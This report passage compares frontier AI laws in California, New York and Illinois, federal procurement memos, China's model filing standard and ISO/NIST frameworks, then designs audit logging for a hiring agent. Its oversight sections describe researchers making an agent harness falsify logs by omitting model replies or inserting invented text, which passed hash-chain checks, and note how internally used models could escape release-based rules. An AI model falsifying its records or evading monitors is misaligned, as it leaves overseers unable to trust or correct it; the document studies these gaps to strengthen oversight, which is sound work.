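New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act reuse California's main definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The comparison below relies on the statutes. For the two newer laws, the sources are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

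| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state; academic research at its accredited universities is exempt | Same thresholds |
| Framework (large developers) | Ten topics, published online | Same topics, "in detail" | Same topics as California |
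| Report at or before deployment | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
| Filing with the state (large developers) | None | Every two years, or sooner after certain changes | Every year, or sooner after certain changes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency agrees to |
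| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for the filing and apparently the report; 1 January 2028 for the framework |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing filing | Same as New York |

The Illinois start date for the transparency report is uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the general start date and January 2028 for the framework and the annual third-party audits, which only Illinois requires. The statute applies the later date only to those two duties, so developers should plan to publish reports from 2027. Large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois will not require for another year, although those that comply with California's law will already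 have one.

*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the three laws as oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The statutes fit this description, except for the filing rule in New York and Illinois, which resembles a licensing requirement. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. Unlike a licence application, the statement need not describe the model; it identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people. A developer that never filed would owe $365,000 a year in daily penalties, plus its share of the state's costs.

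New York's rule could become more demanding because its law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations and consider further reporting or publication requirements. Developers planning for the next two years should watch that office as closely as the legislature.

Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws differ in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see Illinois as adding to a patchwork of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's description fits frontier models better, because a developer can write one framework and one report that meet the strictest wording and use them in all three states. The developer still needs separate filings and the Illinois audit.

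### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. A disclosure law is supposed to produce the evidence that later laws need. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

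It is reasonable for a legislature to leave out a pass mark if it doesn't know which tests predict harm. It could easily choose the wrong tests, and developers would then work towards them for years.

But SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal assessments, but the law gives it no express power to test a model, read a developer's logs or demand the results behind a summary. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They conclude that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave basic choices to the state, such as which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be.

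A remaining concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research. A developer that uses its strongest model only to build the next one never releases it, so rules that take effect at release, such as the requirement to publish a transparency report, never apply to that model. The state's main source of information would then be the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, which the developer writes itself.

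The Carnegie report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic and another at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI.

### The objection that disclosure changes little

Critics argue that publishing a risk assessment does little good if no result can stop a release. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates SB 53 as "vague" on safety, accountability and governance, and as "partial" on security and transparency. The gaps it lists include no prohibition on deployment, no real-time monitoring, no mandatory red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and no dedicated regulator. It attributes these gaps to politics, since California had already rejected stronger provisions.

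SB 53's findings partly support the critics. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, although not all reported consistently or in enough detail. For those companies, the main change is that they can now face a penalty for breaking a promise or making a misleading statement.

Holding developers to their published promises is an improvement over voluntary policies, but it rewards vagueness. If a developer promises not to release any model until its monitor catches 95% of harmful test cases, the attorney general can check whether it kept the promise, whereas a promise of "appropriate monitoring" is nearly impossible to break. New York requires a framework "in detail", which might discourage vague wording, depending on how strictly the state interprets the requirement.

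Disclosure can still help readers who can act on it. The second company, for example, could choose another model if the developer's report showed weak safeguards. Job applicants would find little about hiring in the report. The public will also learn little about incidents at first, because the Office of Emergency Services does not begin its annual incident reports until January 2027. Those reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

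The objection is most convincing when the danger is immediate. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe, perhaps from these disclosures, needs legal authority to respond quickly. SB 53 contains no such emergency power. Even after a frank warning about a model, California could not order its withdrawal under SB 53, whereas the European Commission can do so under the AI Act.

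### Federal bills and state laws

The Trump administration wants a national rule that would override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for one and directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House published a policy framework that it considers "minimally burdensome" for AI companies. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two earlier attempts to block state AI laws through legislation had already failed, and that the administration named the RAISE Act among the laws it objects to. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers remain bound by SB 53 unless Congress or a court displaces it.

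The most detailed proposal so far is the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft's rules for frontier models closely follow those of the three states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

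If Congress passed something similar, a developer's work before a release might change very little. The states would lose the most, because they could not tighten rules that even their defenders call a first step. Supporters of a national rule worry more about the cost of complying with many different laws. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares this burden to shipping on the medieval Rhine, where traders had to pay one toll after another. The cost is modest while three states use nearly the same text, but it could grow if others write their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although it also describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

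The state laws already allow for a federal rule. California and New York can let developers meet their incident reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois accepts compliance with a designated federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule also requires comparable independent audits.

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act (House bill 9925), will lapse unless it is reintroduced. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says members of the next Congress want stricter rules, but any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who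 prefers light regulation. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes that constraint as an opening for a modest law. It could equally result in no law, so developers should prepare for the January start dates in New York and Illinois.

### Conditions of sale to federal agencies

The federal government sets conditions on the language models it buys, mainly through two memoranda from the White House budget office. Neither memorandum stops a company from releasing a model to other customers or the public.

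M-25-21, from April 2025, governs how agencies use AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system in use, provide human oversight and offer affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices unless a senior official grants a waiver. A federal agency that relied on the hiring agent's scores to reject applicants would almost certainly come under these rules. The agency would then need test results and usage data from the second company.

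M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". The order requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. To judge this, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Although the political purpose is narrow, these documents overlap with what developers publish for other reasons, so a developer can reuse much of its system card.

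The federal purchasing rules are stricter for the second company than any of the three state laws. SB 53 imposes no requirements on it, but an agency could refuse to buy the hiring agent if the company can't explain how it monitors the agent or can't get a model card from the developer.

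## China's approval before release, and international standards

China's system comes closest, of those covered here, to requiring official approval before release. A company that offers certain generative AI services to the public in China must assess their safety and complete a filing with the regulator. A national standard sets pass rates for the assessment, whereas the EU's AI Act and the American state laws set none. Companies adopt international standards by choice or because a customer insists on them. These standards mostly describe how an organisation should manage AI and leave it to set its own numerical thresholds.

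### Which services have to file

China's filing requirement applies to public services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capability", which broadly means services that could spread opinions or move people to act. The market-entry firm AppInChina explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company must file if it developed or fine-tuned the model itself or runs it independently. A company whose application directly uses an already filed model only has to register the application with a local office of the regulator.

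The hiring agent would probably fall outside these rules if only recruiters used it, because the national standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a version that chatted with applicants. If that version counted as a public service and called a filed model over an interface, the second company would need to register it. If the company also fine-tuned the model on old CVs, it would need the full filing. The same fine-tuning would not make it a frontier developer in California.

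By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* lists totals of 796 and 481 at the end of February. Approval has not stopped companies from launching services. It is harder to tell how strict the regulator is, because its notice gives no figure for refusals.

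An application that is already online must show its model's name and the filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page, so users can find out which model they are using.

### What the provider submits

Providers of generative AI services in China make one filing for the algorithm and another for the service, which the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) calls a "dual filing". The algorithm filing comes from a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, quoted in ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider must submit its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish. Because the service can start before the provider files, the algorithm filing is a notification.

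The generative AI filing is more demanding. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, the 2024 forerunner of the national standard, requires the provider to assess the safety of its service and submit the report. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* describes a provincial review followed by a national one, with the whole process taking three to six months.

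Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. According to ChinaTalk, Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation that many firms now merely register their security assessments with local offices, whereas Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model's safety satisfied them. Both may have described real cases, since procedures change often and are poorly formalised. Sheehan's reading fits the full filing better because, according to Chambers, the regulator may take down services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. The filing works as a licence if the regulator can both withhold it and remove services that lack it.

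### What the national standard tests

The assessment is based on GB/T 45654-2025, a standard in force since 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, so a provider that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow it. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, whose own services have to meet the standard, helped draft it.

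The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from incitement to subvert the state to pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, including by age, gender and health. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The assessment then works with these minimum figures:

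| What the assessor tests | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 judged by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both tests |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data | No bank | 4,000 items of each type judged by people, and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable by people's count and 98% by software's |

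Of the figures in the table, only the 90% threshold for generated content appears in the main text. The others come from an appendix headed "for reference". The appendix also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and for monthly updates to the question banks.

The test of questions the model should answer is a sensible addition, because without it a provider could pass the refusal test with a model that refused everything. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other topics, so a model can't pass by avoiding politics.

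The 90% mark applies to what the model produces before any filter, so a provider can't get a poor model through the test by blocking its bad answers on the way to the user. The sample is also large enough to be informative, since a model with a true rate of 88% would pass a random test of 1,000 questions only about 3% of the time.

The pass mark is an average over all the risks, which matters a lot for uses such as hiring. The content bank needs only 50 questions on age discrimination, or 2.5% of the minimum total, so a model that failed all of them could still score 97.5%. It might also pass the refusal test, because the 20 questions required on each risk make up 4% of that bank and the standard allows 5% of answers to be wrong.

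The choice of questions is another weakness. The standard suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions and use it to improve the model, but it does not require them to keep those questions out of the later assessment. A high score may therefore partly reflect the model's earlier exposure to the questions. None of the 31 risks concerns an agent that exceeds its authority or hides what it is doing. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, and the list of risks supports this.

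### Monitoring, logs, labels and complaints

Once a service is released, GB/T 45654-2025 also requires its provider to monitor inputs continuously for attacks, deal promptly with safety problems it finds, and repeat its own safety assessment after important model updates. The provider must employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and announce when it will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material.

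None of these requirements has a pass rate. To check input monitoring, an assessor looks for a monitoring system, a method for detecting attacks, and logs or records. A monitor that misses most attacks could pass this check if it was properly documented. China sets numerical standards for what a model writes but, like the EU, does not specify how well monitoring must work.

The standard's most specific logging requirement covers models that run on a user's own device. The provider must collect and retain safety logs on the device, which must be able to upload or export them. The fullest statement on logging for services in general is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 released on 15 September 2025 (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Under the framework, operators should "maintain operational logs for large model services,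 including system and user activities", as quoted in a 2026 report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues on managing the risks of AI agents.

Bengio and colleagues describe the framework as "mandating" these logs, but Sheehan and Singer point out that it is not a binding regulatory document. The log requirement is better read as strong guidance that may become binding. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and China has already made its guidance on labelling AI-generated content binding.

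Bengio and colleagues also see regulators and standards bodies converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. The law does not yet require all of this, since Article 12 of the AI Act has no rule on tampering and the Chinese framework can't be enforced directly.

The labelling rules require both explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data. In late 2025 the regulator was taking action over missing labels of both kinds, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025). GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to have a working channel for complaints, such as a telephone line or an email address, and a time limit for handling them. The provider chooses the time limit, and the assessor checks the provider's records against it.

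### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Outside China, a company that wants to show a customer it manages AI responsibly is more likely to offer a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard sets requirements for setting up, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system (an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for AI). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2025). No general law requires companies to have the certificate, although a contract can require it.

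Annex A of the standard lists controls, and three of them bear directly on monitoring and transparency:

- A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, requires the organisation to define and document what a system needs while it is running, including at least performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support.
- A.6.2.8, on event logs, requires it to decide at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, and at the very least to keep them while the system is in use.
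- A.8.2, on information for users, requires it to work out what users need to know and to tell them.

An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission in a document called a statement of applicability. A customer should therefore ask for that statement along with the certificate, and check that the certificate's scope includes the product it is buying.

Suppose the second company decides to log only final scores and monitor only response times, documents both decisions, and follows them. An auditor would struggle to find fault unless the company's own risk assessment called for more. So the company could hold a valid certificate even if nobody there could explain why the agent had rejected an applicant.

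The certificate is still evidence that somebody is responsible for monitoring, that written procedures exist, and that an outsider has compared at least a sample of the company's practice with them. A company without any of this is unlikely to monitor well. But the auditor examines the organisation and does not measure how many harmful sessions a monitor catches. When the developer replaces its model, the second company's certificate stays valid even if its monitor no longer works on the new model.

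### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary guidance, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. Its recommendations fall under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Measure 2.4 recommends that organisations monitor how a system and its components function and behave in production. Manage 4.1 recommends that they carry out a monitoring plan after deployment, with ways to collect users' input, appeal or override decisions, respond to incidents and take the system out of service. Under Manage 2.4, someone should have the responsibility and the means to switch off a system that departs from its intended use.

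These items are more useful for a release decision than the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 because they connect monitoring with the power to act on it. Under the framework, organisations also review minimum performance and risk thresholds before explicitly deciding whether to deploy, as Bengio and colleagues note. But each organisation sets its own thresholds, so a customer learns almost nothing from a vendor's claim to be "aligned with" the framework until the vendor discloses its thresholds.

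### Pass rates against processes

An outsider with the question bank and access to the model can repeat the Chinese content test and may get a different score, which makes a false claim risky. But the test covers only the risks foreseen when it was written, and providers will prepare their models for its questions. A process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 can also cover risks that nobody had heard of when it was written, since the organisation has to keep reviewing its risks. However, a company can meet the standard with weak monitoring that it has documented well, and the standard does little for practitioners who told NIST they don't know what to monitor.

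Before buying, an employer could require the second company to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and also to pass a test of its monitor. The test would be narrow, but the company would fail it if the monitor flagged fewer than, say, 90% of a set of test sessions that the employer wrote and kept secret.

### Logging and transparency standards in preparation

Standards on logging could fall between these two types, because an auditor can check whether a particular event appears in a log. ISO/IEC 24970 will describe common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, lists the final draft that Smith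 reported in June as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests that DIN expected the international edition this year. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives the European edition's publication date as 14 June 2027.

CEN-CENELEC sent out the separate European draft for Article 12, prEN 18229-1, for comment in May 2026. The German engineering association VDE explains that the draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and which events are useful for monitoring by the provider and by the deployer. The draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and distinguishes internal changes to a system, such as its performance or data, from external ones, such as its users. For the hiring agent, a model update would be an internal change and a new group of applicants an external one.

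Work on transparency is further along. The AI Standards Hub lists the transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, as a European standard dated 2025. It gives companies a common vocabulary for what they disclose but doesn't determine how much they must disclose.

If the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 appears on its listed date, the second company will have less than six months to compare its logs with the final text before its high-risk duties begin. It would do better to build its logs from the drafts now, in a format that is easy to change.

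## What to log, how long to keep it and who may read it

Article 12 of the AI Act sets out the purposes of logging, but the standards that should supply the details are unfinished, so the second company has to write its own specification. It can start from a likely complaint, such as an applicant writing that the agent scored her unfairly four months ago. Someone who was not involved would have to work out from the log what the agent received, what it did and who had authorised it.

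### One complete entry

The table shows an invented log entry for step seven of a ten-step session. The agent has just sent the model a CV and a vacancy, and the model has returned a score and a request to save it.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 2027-12-06, 09:14:07.312 UTC | The order of events |
| Trace and step | Trace 7c1e, step 7, follows step 6 | Which task the step belongs to |
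| Session and users | Session 204816, applicant A-58213, recruiter R-117 | Whom the step concerned, without names |
| Versions | Agent 3.2, settings 22; model requested: "large"; model that answered: "large-2027-11-20" | Whether an update changed the result |
| Instructions | Scoring prompt 14, hash 5d0b | What the company told the model to do |
| Input | Text store, item 07-in, hash b86e | What the model received |
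| Retrieved material | CV, hash c713; vacancy V-3301, version 4 | Which documents the score relied on |
| Output | Score 62 of 100; full text in item 07-out, hash 2fd9 | What the model answered |
| Tool call | Proposed: save score 62. Executed: save score 62 | Whether the software did what the model proposed |
| Tool result | Score changed from empty to 62 | What changed |
| Permission | Grant G-45: may save scores, may not reject; valid to 31 December | Whether the agent had the authority |
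| Human approval | None required to save a score | Whether a person had to agree, and did |
| Monitor verdict | Monitor 5: suspicion 0.04, alert threshold 0.50, no flag | What the monitor concluded at the time |
| Errors | First model call timed out after 30 seconds, second succeeded | Whether a fault affected the result |
| Chain | Previous hash e81a, own hash 07f3 | Whether anyone has altered the log since |

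The entry gives the location and hash of the CV and the prompt instead of their full text. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. Leaving out the full text keeps the entry small and lets the company restrict or delete a CV without changing the log.

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI, which *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) summarises, have separate fields for the model a caller requested and the model that responded. If the developer moves its customers to a new version overnight, only the second field shows the change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for systems like the hiring agent. One item is whether the log records each call to an outside model, the answer and the version, so that an investigator can reconstruct the model's part in a result. *ComplianceAtlas*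 (2026), which describes a tool for finding gaps in AI Act compliance, counts logging only a sample of a system's events as a gap.

Log entries also need the version number of each document retrieved. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked customers' identities for a consumer credit product. An outdated policy had stayed in the agents' document store, so they demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. The problem went unnoticed until an internal audit. With version numbers in the log, a single search can list every customer affected.

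The log entry separates what the model proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result, as *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) recommends. If the model proposes a score of 62 and a bug makes the software save 26, the separate fields show where the error arose. Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. In the paper's tests on synthetic logs, every result of a structured search for guardrail decisions was relevant, compared with about 1 in 100 results of a plain text search.

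There is no separate field for the model's chain of thought, and researchers disagree about whether there should be. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because its form varies between models, it can contain private or proprietary information, and the developer's contract may forbid logging it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, lists it among ten signals that a reviewer needs, but calls it "a claim to test, not a record". If the developer supplies the reasoning, the second company should keep it in the restricted text store, labelled as the agent's own account. Finding no sign of bias in the reasoning would be little proof that the agent was unbiased.

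### How traces link steps, and why they break

The trace number connects the entry to the other nine steps. Under a web standard called W3C Trace Context, each request has a header named "traceparent" that carries the trace number and the number of the step that sent the request. The receiving program records that step as the parent of its own entries. If the developer's servers do the same, the two companies can later match their records without sharing a database.

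Agents also communicate through newer protocols, including MCP, which connects a model to tools and data sources, and A2A, which lets agents from different suppliers exchange messages. *The Two-Ledger Model* identifies these connections as the points where trace information must be preserved. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to put the trace information in the message itself and log one entry when an agent sends the message and another when the next agent receives it. A sending entry with no matching receiving entry then shows where the link broke.

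In many systems, agents don't pass trace information to each other. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes one such system, in which five agents each write their own log. Following one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached.

Other breaks are harder to notice. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a tool nobody has set up for tracing leaves no entry. An entry may also record what a program declared without confirming that it happened. For example, the hiring agent's log could show a rejection email as sent even though the mail server refused it.

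A complete trace may still not show whose authority the agent was using. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research in which different delegations of authority produced identical ordinary logs. If two recruiters can both instruct the hiring agent, each log entry has to name the recruiter the agent was acting for.

Records are hardest to join when different firms hold them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), audit rules are written for one application and one transaction, but an agent's work leaves logs that have several owners and are timed by different clocks. The second company's contract with the developer should therefore require both to pass on the trace number, synchronise their clocks, keep matching records for an agreed time and name someone who will answer requests for them. Some developers already offer part of this. Anthropic's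 *API and data retention* lists a trial feature that exports OpenTelemetry trace entries to a service the customer chooses. Before release, the second company can send a marked test application through the whole system and check that the records of all ten steps come back under one trace number.

### What a hash chain proves

The applicant's lawyer may suspect that the company edited the log after the complaint arrived. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

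h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its hash, and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but this example uses a toy function to keep the numbers small. H(a, b) is the remainder after dividing 31a + b by 997, h(0) is 0, and each entry has a code number.

| Entry | Code | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent opens the CV | 101 | 31 × 0 + 101 = 101 | 101 |
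| 2. The agent saves a score of 62 | 62 | 31 × 101 + 62 = 3,193 | 202 |
| 3. The agent sends the score to the recruiter | 205 | 31 × 202 + 205 = 6,467 | 485 |

The company gives the last hash, 485, to the employer. Later, somebody changes the score in entry 2 from 62 to 82. The second hash becomes 222 and the third becomes 108, so when the employer recomputes the chain, it no longer ends in 485. With this toy function, a forger could easily find another change that still gives 485, but SHA-256 is designed to make that search infeasible.

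The check works only because the employer holds a copy of the last hash. Otherwise, whoever controls the log could change entry 2, recompute every later hash and present a consistent chain. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a tamper-evident log for agents on personal computers but excludes this case from its guarantees, because a person with full control of the machine can rebuild the log. If the company deposits its latest hash with an outsider every hour, a forger can avoid detection only by limiting changes to entries made since the last deposit.

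Bindschaedler and colleagues store hashes on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $9 a day for the hiring agent. They consider this justified mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. The second company and its customers already have contracts, so they can name an auditor or a timestamping service instead.

Zhang arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. The program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the company discloses only the hashes on the path from that entry to the top, which came to 448 bytes in a log of 10,000 entries. For the hiring agent's 400,000 entries a day, the proof would take 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. The company could prove to a court that the applicant's entry is in the log without revealing anyone else's.

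Neither structure can reveal an omission. If the agent never logs entry 2, the chain goes straight from entry 1 to entry 3 and ends in 345. The company deposits 345 and the employer later computes the same value, so the check succeeds.

### A record that the agent does not write

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain would expose false records written by a coding agent's harness, the software that calls tools for the model and usually writes the log as well. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify the log in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

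Harnesses also lose information without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 out of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records revealed the gaps. Dai and colleagues also had language models examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

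Careful reading did not make up for this. When the researchers made one change in each of 115 records, the most cautious of three AI readers flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

Keeping a second record outside the harness worked. This record included every message between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared the two records. Events found only in the outside record were omissions from the harness's record, and events found only in the harness's record were inventions or alterations. With all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

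The comparison did less well in an earlier test, catching 109 of 115 alterations but also flagging 37 of the 115 originals. After the researchers extended their list of harmless differences, it flagged only one original. A company adopting the method should therefore expect to adjust the rules to its own logs before it can rely on the alarms. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the figures may not apply to hiring, but the reason the method works does not depend on the task.

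For the hiring agent, the second company can route all calls to the developer through a gateway run by another team, with passwords the agent's team does not hold. The company also needs records of what the agent does, which the applicant database and the mail server can provide. If the agent's log shows 3,000 rejections in a month and the mail server shows 3,004, someone has to explain why four rejection emails are missing from the agent's log.

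The developer's own copy can provide a further check. For one set of runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls, and every one matched their outside record exactly.

### Legal findings, reconstructed decisions and checkable claims

Even a complete and accurate log may not be enough to answer a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a log can support a yes-or-no finding about a particular event only if it assigns events to the categories the law uses and records the relation on which the answer depends. For example, an ordinary log shows that an agent sent a file, but it can't show whether health data left the company unless it also marks the file as health data and the recipient as external.

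The same applies to whether a recruiter could have stopped a rejection, which depends on whether the recruiter had the authority and enough time. The log should therefore record when the agent notified the recruiter and when the email went out. Janssen argues for the criterion and has planned an experiment with expert panels, but has not yet reported results. The criterion also excludes discrimination, which is a pattern across many decisions. To look for such a pattern, the second company must be able to group its log entries by vacancy, model version and, where the law allows, characteristics such as age.

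*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets a reviewer judge whether the decision was adequate. A log entry showing that an agent scored a CV at 09:14 provides only the first kind. To reconstruct the decision, a reviewer also needs to know what information was available, which model and thresholds applied, and whether a person intervened.

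Existing trace formats differ in how much of this they preserve. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) checked six formats, including those of Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, for seven properties of a decision. On a strict count, completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, and no format fully captured the agent's reasoning. With only one worked example per format, the comparison shows that the choice of format matters but is too small to rank the vendors.

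Ren and colleagues surveyed studies of trading agents and found none that recorded all ten signals needed to reconstruct a decision. The signals recorded less often included records from outside the agent, such as a broker's statement, and the result of repeating the decision on identical inputs. The survey ranks outside records above the agent's account of itself. Repeating the decision would also help with the applicant's complaint, but only while the developer still offers the model version that scored her, so the second company should do it early.

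Guda and colleagues describe a credit deployment that provides the clearest evidence from practice. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state the principal reasons accurately. None of the agent frameworks could by itself produce a record of each decision adequate for such a notice. The company had logs of tool calls, but nobody could match them to customers' cases. One agent retrieved documents, another drew conclusions from them and a third combined the results, so the company had to treat the messages between agents as its main evidence. This is one company's experience, reported by the practitioners involved, but the hiring agent has the same structure. The second company should attach the application's case number to every tool call and every message from the start.

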